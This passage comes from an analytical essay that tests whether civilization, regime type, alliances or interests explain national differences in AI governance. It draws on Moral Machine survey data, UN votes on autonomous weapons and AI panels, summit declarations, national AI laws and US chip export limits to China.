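| Eastern | Confucian countries such as Japan and Taiwan; Islamic ones such as Indonesia and Pakistan | Weaker preference for the young and for people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and places once under French rule | Stronger preference for the young, women, the fit and people of high status; weaker preference for humans over pets |

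These groups differ from Huntington's civilizations, which separate Orthodox countries from the West, Confucian countries from Islamic ones, and France from Latin America.

The method also makes the divisions look sharper than they are. Clustering produces groups even when countries differ only gradually. Before clustering, Awad and colleagues put each preference on a common scale of distance from the average, so the clusters leave out what all countries share. A country can be far below the average in its preference for the young and still prefer them. The same problem affects later uses of the data. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses the country scores to judge robots controlled by language models, on a scale where 0 marks the country with the weakest preference, even if it still has that preference.

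Measured values predict some of the differences. The further a country's values are from American values in the World Values Survey, the more its people's choices differed from those of Americans (rank correlation 0.49). Cultural distance therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the rankings. Wealth and institutions also mattered, as people in poorer countries with a weaker rule of law were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. All these results come from people who chose to visit a popular website and were probably more interested in technology than their compatriots.

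Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that visitors could not ask the car to treat people equally. In their survey of Americans and Britons, 87.7 percent of respondents who had to choose between saving women and saving men chose women. When other respondents could also choose equal treatment, 97.9 percent did. Awad and colleagues replied that the wording had made equality attractive, because the word "kill" appeared only in the other two options. With more neutral wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions.

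They also published the answers of 585,531 visitors who set their preferences with sliders and could leave each one in the middle. These visitors still favoured the young, larger groups and people who crossed legally, but the most common choice for sex, fitness and social status was equality. So some of the contrast between the clusters concerns distinctions that many people reject when asked directly. But Bigman and Gray surveyed people in only two Western countries, so their results cannot establish whether people in the Eastern or Southern cluster would also reject these distinctions.

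### The same principles, different meanings

Published principles for AI agree even more closely than public opinion does. In 2019 Jobin and colleagues sorted the principles in 84 documents into eleven groups. A year later Fjeld and colleagues found eight common themes in 36 influential documents and concluded that the discussion was beginning to converge.

*The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) counts the principles in AI ethics documents by country. Transparency was the most frequent principle in both Europe, including Russia, and Asia, where it appeared in documents from countries including China, India, Japan, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. These countries span most of Huntington's civilizations. The count is crude (Amsterdam appears as a country), and it records only whether a principle appears, not what the writers meant by it.

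*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021) compares the principles of a Chinese government committee with those of the EU's expert group, and argues that similar principles can have different meanings and serve different goals. If so, this is the kind of agreement that Wong thought might have hardly any content. But comparing one Chinese and one European text cannot show that culture is the reason for the difference. The Chinese committee worked for a one-party state and the European group for a union of democracies, so regime type would explain it equally well.

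Shared wording may not reflect shared values. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) cites Hagendorff's observation that the most common principles are often the easiest to express mathematically, so engineers may have favoured them for practical reasons. The paper also notes that American documents include privacy even though the United States lacks robust privacy laws. A country's published principles are therefore weak evidence of how it will regulate.

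### Whether governments follow their publics

Public anxiety about AI does not consistently coincide with strict regulation across Europe, the United States and China. Europe's public is nervous, and the EU emphasizes safety. The American public is also nervous, but its government has emphasized innovation. China combines an optimistic public with close state control.

In all 50 US states, more people worry that there will be too little AI regulation than too much, according to *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*, a dev.ua news article on the Stanford report. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults in which nearly two-thirds said that AI was advancing too quickly. But 67 percent did not trust the government to regulate it, which may weaken support for any particular law.

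Lundgren and Tallberg's results allow a more direct test, because they describe the approach of each power in the same terms as their proposals. They associate the United States with innovation, self-regulation by firms and national rules, and the EU with safety, government authority and international rules. China's approach combines innovation with state control and national rules, though it also includes some management of risk. Adding up the effects for each country gives the chance that people there would choose a given approach. For the American approach among Americans, the calculation starts from the 42.8 percent who would choose innovation, government authority and national rules, and subtracts 2.8 points for replacing governments with firms:

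42.8 − 2.8 = 40.0 percent

A proposal of average popularity would get 50 percent.

| Public | Its own government's approach | The EU's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | 40% | 60% |
| Germans | 65% | 65% |
| Chinese | 57% | 54% |

Americans prefer the EU's approach to AI regulation over their own government's by a wide margin, so a difference in public values cannot explain why the two approaches differ. The interests of American AI companies are a more plausible explanation, though the survey does not test it.

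The Chinese results are also surprising because policy matches public opinion better in China than in the United States. If public values affect policy mainly where voters have influence, the reverse should be true. The Chinese government may be responding to its public, or the public may have adopted the government's view, and a single survey is not enough to tell which.

Officials sometimes reject a public preference on principle. In 2017 a German ethics commission ruled that self-driving cars must not distinguish between people by age, although saving the young was one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data. Awad and colleagues warned that such a rule would provoke a strong backlash the first time a car sacrificed children. Lundgren and Tallberg also expect policies favouring innovation and self-regulation to meet more public resistance. If they are right, public opinion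 may influence AI policy more than it has so far.

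## How governments have voted on AI at the United Nations

In UN votes on AI, governments have divided mainly by their military interests and their view of the UN's role, and civilization has predicted little about how they voted. Most AI texts passed without a vote or with only a few dissenters, who came from several civilizations and included both democracies and autocracies. The exception is a Russian draft on AI governance, which a committee approved in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Its opponents objected mostly to procedure, and hardly any of the reported objections concerned values.

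### The recorded votes

The UN General Assembly usually votes on a text twice, first as a draft in one of its main committees, to which all 193 member states belong, and some weeks later in the full Assembly. The First Committee deals with disarmament and the Second with economic and financial questions. Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, so governments risk little by voting for one.

The UN release *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the dissenters in three December 2025 votes. Another UN release, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), covers a vote on a panel of scientists. Computer Weekly lists the dissenters in 2023, and EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) lists some of the opponents in the latest vote.

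| Date | Subject | For–against–abstaining | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Autonomous weapons (committee) | 164–5–8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey, United Arab Emirates |
| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
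| December 2025 | Military AI | 167–5–5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |
| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | 44 states |
| February 2026 | Members of the scientific panel | 117–2–2 | Paraguay, United States | Tunisia, Ukraine |
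| November 2026 | AI governance (committee) | 79–57–47 | 57 states, including the US, the UK, EU members and Japan | 47 states, including Zambia |

Autonomous weapons can find and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. Austria and 43 other states introduced the first General Assembly resolution on them, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). The full Assembly voted for it in December 2023 by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations*, 2024). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reports later committee votes of 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions (*161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024), and 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). In autumn 2026, 163 states were in support, according to *163 states support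 UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Much of this movement is probably due to changes in attendance. In 2023, for example, 177 states took part in the committee vote, but only 167 took part in the full Assembly vote that followed.

The list of dissenters changed more than the totals did. In 2023, 13 states opposed the text or abstained. Five of them, India, Mali, Niger, Syria and the United Arab Emirates, did neither in December 2025, though some may have been absent. The United States, Argentina, Burundi, Nicaragua and Poland had joined the dissenters by then.

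### Why near-unanimous votes test little

A theory is useful only if it makes fewer mistakes than always guessing the most common answer. Guessing that every state would vote for the military AI text would have been wrong for 10 of 177 states, or 6 percent. Predicting that the West would oppose the text and the rest of the world would support it would have done much worse, because only one of the roughly 35 UN members in Huntington's West, the United States, voted against it. Predicting that autocracies would oppose it would also have failed, since dozens of them did not.

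Such votes can refute a theory that predicts a split on the question, but they can't rank several theories that all predict one. They also don't show that governments want the same rules. The military AI text mainly arranged a few days of informal talks in Geneva, and a government could support those talks and still oppose any rule that came out of them. The Dutch delegate, who introduced the text with 63 co-sponsors, told the committee that its backers did not "presume a fixed endpoint", according to United Nations transcripts.

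The ten dissenters on military AI are more informative than the 167 supporters. They include the core states of two civilizations, Russia and the United States, as well as two Islamic states, two Latin American states and an African state. Neither alliances nor regime type would predict that the United States and Israel would vote with Russia and North Korea. Military interest explains most of the opposition, because Russia, Israel and the United States use advanced weapons in war and have reason to avoid limits on them. None of these explanations fits Burundi's vote.

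China did not join Russia in voting against any of the three texts in December 2025, although both are autocracies that oppose American dominance in technology. This result does fit Huntington's theory, which puts the two countries at the head of separate civilizations. But their interests also differed, because Russia was fighting a war in which drones were a central weapon and China was not.

### Nuclear command

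The vote on nuclear command divided states more. In the resolution, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, until states eliminate the weapons. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports a committee vote of 115 in favor, 8 against and 44 abstaining. The full Assembly's vote was 118–9–44.

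Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and six of them voted against. The following comparison is an original calculation from the published list of opponents.

| Group | Voted against | Did not vote against | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed states | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| Other UN members | 3 | 181 | 1.6% |

The odds of voting against were about 121 times as high for nuclear-armed states as for other states, calculated as (6 ÷ 3) ÷ (3 ÷ 181). That figure is imprecise because so few states voted against, but none of the other explanations fits the votes nearly as well. Of NATO's 32 members, only the three with nuclear weapons voted against. The six nuclear-armed opponents include both democracies and autocracies, and some are military rivals.

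A theory of interests predicts that states with nuclear weapons will object to demands about those weapons, so the vote does not reveal a disagreement over values. The United States opposed a text much like its own promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control, perhaps because it did not want the Assembly to supervise that promise or tie it to disarmament.

### The autonomous weapons talks

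The Assembly has used resolutions on autonomous weapons to try to move governments towards a treaty. These resolutions need only a majority to pass, but they are not binding. The negotiations take place elsewhere, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members could agree on binding rules, but they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

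The convention's members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to negotiate a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. After a week of talks, the delegates agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). They left open whether it would be binding. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) attributes this to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

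More than 100 states wanted binding law, but Britain, France and Germany also resisted it, according to BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a short summary of a Guardian report. If that is right, the West was divided at the conference. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand wanted to negotiate a treaty, while the larger Western military powers did not want to commit themselves. Belgium and Germany are both democracies, members of NATO and the EU, and Western in Huntington's sense, so civilization, regime type and alliance do not explain why they differed. A more likely reason is that their arms industries differ in importance.

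A vote in the Assembly can reveal little about a government's position. Britain, France and Germany were not among the 13 states that opposed the autonomous weapons text or abstained in December 2025. In that text, the Assembly called for work on the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". At the conference less than a year later, all three reportedly resisted binding rules.

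Public opinion doesn't explain this resistance well, since Germans and Britons preferred international rules in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey.

### From consensus to a vote on the scientific panel

Governments at first agreed more easily on civilian AI. The Assembly adopted its first AI resolution without a vote on 21 March 2024, according to the Chinese news report *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议* (王, 2026). The United States had drafted the resolution. In July 2024 the Assembly also adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity.

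That September, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) traces the months of negotiation over how the two would work and notes that negotiators limited the text to non-military AI. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks and publish a yearly report. The dialogue is a forum where governments and others discuss policy, and neither it nor the panel can make rules.

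The Assembly adopted the plan by consensus in August 2025. Supporters praised it for different reasons, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, wanted developing countries to participate fully in AI governance and stressed sovereignty and help with building capacity. Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence and the participation of groups other than governments. These differences could have caused a dispute, but both sides accepted the same institutions. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues recommend this kind of "incompletely theorized agreement."

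In February 2026 Guterres proposed the panel's members, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its delegate called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and objected to UN attempts to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2. Only 121 states voted, so the supporters were about 61 percent of the UN's membership. Two of the panel's members are American and two are Chinese, according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

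None of the reasons governments gave were cultural. The United States objected to the UN's role. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because one of the experts, Andrei Neznamov, was Russian. Ukraine's delegate said his links with a Russian state-owned bank and other institutions might be a conflict of interest. Israel, which had voted with the United States against the military texts in December, joined an EU statement welcoming the panel. The American allies Australia, Canada and South Korea also joined the statement, as did mainly Orthodox countries such as Georgia, Moldova and Armenia.

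### The divided vote of November 2026

In November 2026 Russia asked the Second Committee to endorse the work of the panel and the dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. There were 47 abstentions according to EconoTimes, which cites a UN press release, and 42 according to the Russian delegation. EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, but it must have taken place on 24 November in New York, since Коммерсантъ published the result before midnight there. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

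Parts of the draft resolution concern values. According to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, the committee calls for preserving cultural and linguistic diversity and strengthening digital sovereignty, meaning a state's control over its own data and technology. The draft also includes a commitment to protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Other provisions, such as the transfer of technology to poorer countries, concern money and power. The sponsors left out military uses.

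The reported objections fall mostly under procedure and the UN's role:

| Government | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
| EU (through Ireland) | Against | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process in advance |
| United Kingdom | Against | It lacked consensus |
| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural objections |
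| Mexico | For | States should respect the panel's and dialogue's existing mandates |
| Zambia | Abstained | No secure funding for poorer countries to take part in the second dialogue |

The United States may have objected more because of its interests than because of procedure. RAPSI reports that some negotiators complained about too much emphasis on open-source technology, which anyone can use and change. Such technology helps countries without leading AI companies, but may reduce revenue for companies that sell access to closed systems. The United States was probably objecting to the same emphasis. Other negotiators complained that Russia was creating a parallel process and quoting selectively from the summary of the first dialogue.

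Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy UN ambassador, rejected the procedural explanations as excuses. He said some states opposed prioritizing developing countries and disliked the text's stated concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology. He may be partly right, because diplomats often find it easier to criticize a procedure than to refuse help to poorer countries. But disputes over development do not usually lead 57 states to vote against a text. At the same meeting, the committee approved a text on trade and development by 134 votes to 3, also with 47 abstentions.

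Russia's role as sponsor probably mattered as well. Chumakov said that Russia had removed the most disputed provisions during the talks, yet 57 states still voted against the draft. In December 2025, 52 states had opposed an Assembly text on weapons in space that called for work on a treaty drafted by Russia and China, and in 2019, 60 had voted against Russia's proposal for a cybercrime treaty. The similar totals suggest that much the same group opposes Russian proposals on different subjects, although they don't prove that the same states voted against each one.

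Russia's support varied more. Its space text received 123 votes and its AI draft 79, while abstentions rose from 5 to 47. If many of the new abstentions came from states that had backed the space text, those governments did not want to endorse Russia's AI draft but would not vote against it.

The United States and the EU voted on the same side in November for different reasons. The EU had supported the panel and the dialogue from the beginning, and now objected that Russia was interfering with a related process. The United States had rejected both institutions, so the shared vote is not evidence of shared values. The vote on the panel nine months earlier is a better guide to their values, because the two had to take a position on the institutions themselves, and they disagreed.

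### What civilization, regime type and alliances could predict

In November, a guess that every state would vote "for" would have been wrong about all 57 opponents and all 47 abstainers:

57 + 47 = 104 of 183 states, or 57 percent

This figure and those below are original calculations from the UN's totals. A theory has far more room to improve on the guess here than in the earlier votes.

News reports identify the votes of fewer than a quarter of the states, which is too few to score the theories. But the vote totals limit how accurate each theory could be. A rule that predicts only "for" or "against" is wrong about all 47 abstainers. A rule that predicts only the West will vote against makes further errors, because 57 states opposed the draft and Huntington's West has only about 35 UN members. Even if all 35 opposed it, at least 57 − 35 = 22 opponents came from other civilizations, so the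 rule makes at least 47 + 22 = 69 errors.

The United States and its allies also cannot account for all 57 votes against. NATO's members, together with Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, the Philippines and Thailand, number 38, so at least 19 of the opponents were outside these alliances. The measure of regime type that Ito uses would count about 125 UN members as democracies. Ten UN members did not vote, so at least about 115 democracies did, and at most 57 of them voted against.

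Support for the draft did not fully match membership in the Group of 77. Russia, Belarus and Mexico are outside the group but voted for the draft, while Paraguay is a member but voted against it.

| Rule | Fewest possible errors | Largest possible reduction from 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Western countries against, others for | 69 | 34% |
| US and its allies against, others for | 66 | 37% |
| Democracies against, others for | 58 | 44% |
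| Group of 77 for, others against | 51 | 51% |

These are best cases, and the true number of errors could be much higher for any of the rules, so they do not prove that membership of the Group of 77 predicted the vote best. The result for regime type also depends on how democracy is defined, and a stricter definition could fit better. The result for civilization is more informative, because dividing countries into the West and the rest could remove at most about a third of the errors. A more generous test would allow each civilization its own position, such as abstention for Latin American countries, but checking this would require the full list of votes.

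Regime type predicts the votes identified in reports best when each country is counted separately, but its lead over civilization is too small to rank them when the EU counts as one vote. If all EU members voted as Ireland's statement implies, the known votes are 36 against and six in favour. The five sponsors are autocracies and nearly all the known opponents are democracies, so regime type wrongly predicts only Mexico's vote. Civilization wrongly predicts six: Japan, Paraguay, and the mainly Orthodox EU members Greece, Bulgaria, Romania and Cyprus. Group of 77 membership wrongly predicts four. But 27 of the 36 known opponents are EU members, which coordinate their votes. Counting them as one vote leaves civilization with two errors and regime type with one.

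The Group of 77 did not vote as a bloc either, although a single delegate had spoken for it about the panel in August 2025 and February 2026. Of its 133 members with a UN vote (its other member, Palestine, has none), at least 123 took part. At most 76 of them can have supported Russia's draft, because three of the 79 votes in favour came from outside the group, so at least 47 voted against or abstained. Zambia's complaint about funding suggests that some members wanted practical help more than another endorsement of the UN's role.

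### The change in the American position

The United States has changed its position on AI at the UN more than any other leading power, and in less than two years.

| Date | Text | American position |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Autonomous weapons | For |
| March 2024 | First Assembly resolution on AI | Drafted it |
| Autumn 2024 | Military AI | For |
| August 2025 | Scientific panel and dialogue | Let it pass without a vote |
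| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons, military AI and nuclear command | Against all three |
| February 2026 | Panel members | Asked for a vote and opposed them |
| November 2026 | AI governance | Against |

American culture did not change much between autumn 2024 and December 2025, but the government changed when Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. The American delegation explained its 2025 vote on military AI by warning of "centralized control over a critical technology". Klare links the vote to Trump's aim of global dominance in AI and to the technology industry's complaints about international controls. Both are interests rather than cultural values, but the United States also led in AI in 2024, when it voted for a similar text, so its lead alone cannot explain the change. The new administration took a different view of how UN rules would affect that lead.

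Part of the change reflects a wider US rejection of UN resolutions. On the day in August 2025 when the Assembly adopted the plan for the panel, the United States called a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to oppose it. In October 2026 it cast the only vote against a committee text on the illegal trade in small arms, which the committee had approved without a vote from 2022 to 2025, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). In November it opposed several drafts on development and tax, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026). It also opposed a text on sand and dust storms because the text mentioned meetings in Tehran. Its votes on AI are therefore weak evidence of what Americans, or even their government, want from AI in particular.

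A cultural explanation is still possible, since Trump's voters and his opponents' voters may hold different values, and the election may have changed which values guided policy. But that divide is within one country, so neither Huntington's civilizations nor the distance between two national averages can measure it.

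## AI agreements, laws and the chip trade

When a position on AI has had drawbacks for a government, such as lost sales or new duties for its own companies, commercial and military interests have usually explained its choice best. In 2026 the United States let the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), an Islamic monarchy, buy advanced chips without licences. A year earlier it had threatened to withhold chips from countries, many of them democratic allies, that tax or regulate American technology companies. Regime type explains some cases better, above all China's control of political content, but Huntington's civilizations explain very little.

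### Summit declarations and a treaty

Summit declarations are not binding, but governments still refuse to sign some. In February 2025, about 60 countries and organizations signed the Paris AI summit's declaration, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI. China, India, Japan, France and Germany signed, but the United States and Britain did not. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the text was unclear about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

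Civilization, regime type and alliance do not explain this split, because Western countries, democracies and NATO members were on both sides. The interests of American AI companies explain the US refusal to sign, but they explain Britain's less well, since Britain has few comparable companies. A cultural explanation based on the two countries' shared language and legal tradition would distinguish them from continental Europe, but not from Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, which share both and signed.

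The United States, Britain and China all signed the declaration of the next summit, held in Delhi in February 2026, along with more than 80 other countries and organizations. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The same administration had refused to sign the Paris text, so a change of government cannot explain why the United States signed in Delhi. The Delhi declaration was probably easier to accept because it put more weight on growth and access to AI.

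In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. Its parties promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU, the United States, Britain, Israel, Norway, Iceland, Georgia, Moldova, Andorra and San Marino signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025.

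Support for this treaty follows regime type more closely than support for any other AI agreement. Nearly all its signatories hold competitive elections, but they include Orthodox countries and Japan, so they do not form one of Huntington's civilizations. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the states that negotiated the treaty were democracies and China was not among them. Interests also shaped the treaty's content. Each party must apply it to its public authorities but may choose how to deal with private companies and may exclude national security entirely. A country with large AI companies and a large military could therefore sign without accepting many limits on either.

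### China's organization and the Paris Call

In July 2026, China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia. The media network TV BRICS adds Ethiopia, Kyrgyzstan, Malaysia, Oman, South Africa, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.

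Including China, WAICO has 18 known founders, none of them Western. It therefore fits a division between the West and the rest better than most AI agreements. Eight of the 18 are mainly Muslim, and Huntington had written in 1993 of a "Confucian-Islamic connection" against Western power. But Muslim countries did not act together. In November 2026 the UAE and Qatar signed an American-led declaration on AI supply chains, and Bahrain signed a French one on AI safety. Regime type also fits fairly well, since most of the 18 are autocracies, although Brazil and South Africa are democracies and Indonesia holds competitive elections.

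The interest account can explain why Brazil would join an organization led by an autocracy. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's aims and functions, including wider access to AI technology, common technical standards and support for open-source software. When China proposed the organization in 2025, it offered training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. But the interest account doesn't explain why most developing countries, which could also use such help, have not joined. Membership also commits a government to little so far, so joining is weak evidence of allegiance to China.

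Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, which France launched in November 2026. The first governments to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). They promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced AI models and agreed to publish results that are not sensitive. Companies are to follow safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which lets each country keep its own rules. The French presidency's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes verification among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian version leaves it out.

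None of the accounts predicts this group. Five of the six countries are Western democracies in NATO, but the other 27 members did not sign at first, and the sixth country, Bahrain, is an Islamic monarchy. The interest account does explain why the two leading AI powers would avoid a text that calls for independent evaluation. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, while Google and Meta did not. If three of the largest American AI companies could accept the text, the American government probably refused more because it dislikes international oversight than because of those companies' commercial needs. Companies from Britain, Germany, Italy and Japan also signed without their governments.

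Signing the declaration committed the firms to little. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power.

### What five governments require

Laws are better evidence than declarations of how countries govern AI, because companies have to obey them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk and places the heaviest duties on uses such as hiring and policing. China has no single AI law but has issued several binding regulations since 2022. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Japan passed a law in 2025 that mainly promotes AI and contains no penalties. The United States had no comparable federal law at the start of 2026, although some states, led by California, had passed their own.

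| Government | Labelling AI content | Testing before release | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Required | Required for high-risk systems | Required for many high-risk systems |
| China | Required, both visibly and in the file's data | Required for public services that can influence opinion | Required for the same services |
| South Korea | Required | Risk assessment for the most powerful models | No general duty |
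| Japan | No duty in the AI law | No duty in the AI law | No duty in the AI law |
| United States (federal) | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty |

On these three duties, the EU most resembles China, and the United States most resembles Japan. If culture explained the rules, the EU would most resemble the United States. If regime type and alliances explained them, the EU, the United States, Japan and South Korea would be grouped together, apart from China. The interest account predicts strict rules where there are few leading AI companies and loose rules where there are many. This prediction holds for the EU and the United States, but China has leading companies and strict rules, while Japan has few leading companies and loose rules.

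The comparison is crude because similar duties can differ greatly in their penalties and in which models they cover. A South Korean company that breaks the law faces a fine of at most 30 million won, or about $20,000, whereas the EU can fine a company up to 7 percent of its worldwide sales for the most serious violations. South Korea's rules for powerful models start at 10²⁶ computing operations in training, which is the same level California uses and ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses a serious risk. South Korea's law therefore seems closer to American practice than it does in the table.

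The duties also serve different purposes. European regulators want high-risk systems tested for dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, while Chinese regulators also want to know whether a chatbot will give politically acceptable answers. A defender of the culture account could call this the real difference, but it supports regime type as an explanation at least as strongly, because China's one-party government has an obvious reason, apart from culture, to test political answers.

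The rules may change too quickly to reflect deep cultural values. President Joe Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful American models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months.

### A quarrel within the West

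The United States and the EU have been fighting over digital rules since Trump's return, even though their shared civilization, regime type and alliance would predict agreement. In 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under its law on large online platforms, and Google €2.95 billion for abusing its power in online advertising. It also fined X €120 million under a separate law on online content and transparency.

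In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose new tariffs on countries that keep digital taxes or regulations, and to restrict exports of American chips to them. Four days earlier, the EU had said in a joint statement with the United States that it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. In December the US State Department barred five Europeans, including former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, from entering the country and accused them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans.

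The interest account works best here. The largest fines fell on American companies, whose profits the American government wants to protect and whose power European governments want to limit. The American campaign also extended beyond Europe. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, even though no country is culturally closer to the United States, and Canada then dropped the tax.

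Values do play a part in disputes over online speech. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, 70 percent of Germans but only 28 percent of Americans thought the government should be able to prevent statements that offend minorities. A gap that large could well lead to different laws on hate speech. However, Huntington places both countries in the same civilization, so his categories do not capture this divide. The divide also does not extend to AI rules in general, on which Americans and Germans gave Lundgren and Tallberg similar answers.

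Huntington anticipated such quarrels and argued that economic disputes between America and Europe stir less feeling than disputes with other civilizations. That is now hard to believe, because in its National Security Strategy of December 2025 the American government warned that Europe faced "civilizational erasure" and counted censorship among the causes. Huntington also feared for Western identity and might have recognized the worry, but he wanted America and Europe to cooperate more closely, whereas the American government used the language of civilization to criticize its own allies.

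The alliance account can at least explain why the dispute has limits. The EU still wants American chips and protection, and the two sides negotiated a trade agreement during the dispute.

### Chips for China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the strictness of the limits has varied. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the limits, and three months later it allowed them again, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In January 2026 it eased its policy on sales of a more powerful chip, the H200. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse such sales, but under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they consider each application separately.

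The rule contains a limit that shows what the American government was trying to protect. For any one chip,

shipments to China ≤ 0.5 × shipments to customers in the United States

If Nvidia ships a million of a certain chip to American customers, it may ship at most 500,000 to China, so China can receive no more than a third of the two countries' combined supply. Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, and a laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. These conditions are meant to preserve an American lead and mention no disagreement over values, so they support the capability account.

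Exporters also have to name any remote users from Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Their hostility to the United States or closeness to its rivals distinguishes these places from the dozens of other countries with autocratic governments, so regime type alone does not explain the list.

A better argument that regime type matters comes from the 1980s, when Japan, a democracy and an ally, overtook the United States in memory chips. The American government responded with trade agreements and tariffs, but it did not try to deny Japan advanced technology. China may receive harsher treatment because it is an autocracy or because it is a military rival, and it is impossible to tell which from this one case, since Japan was neither.

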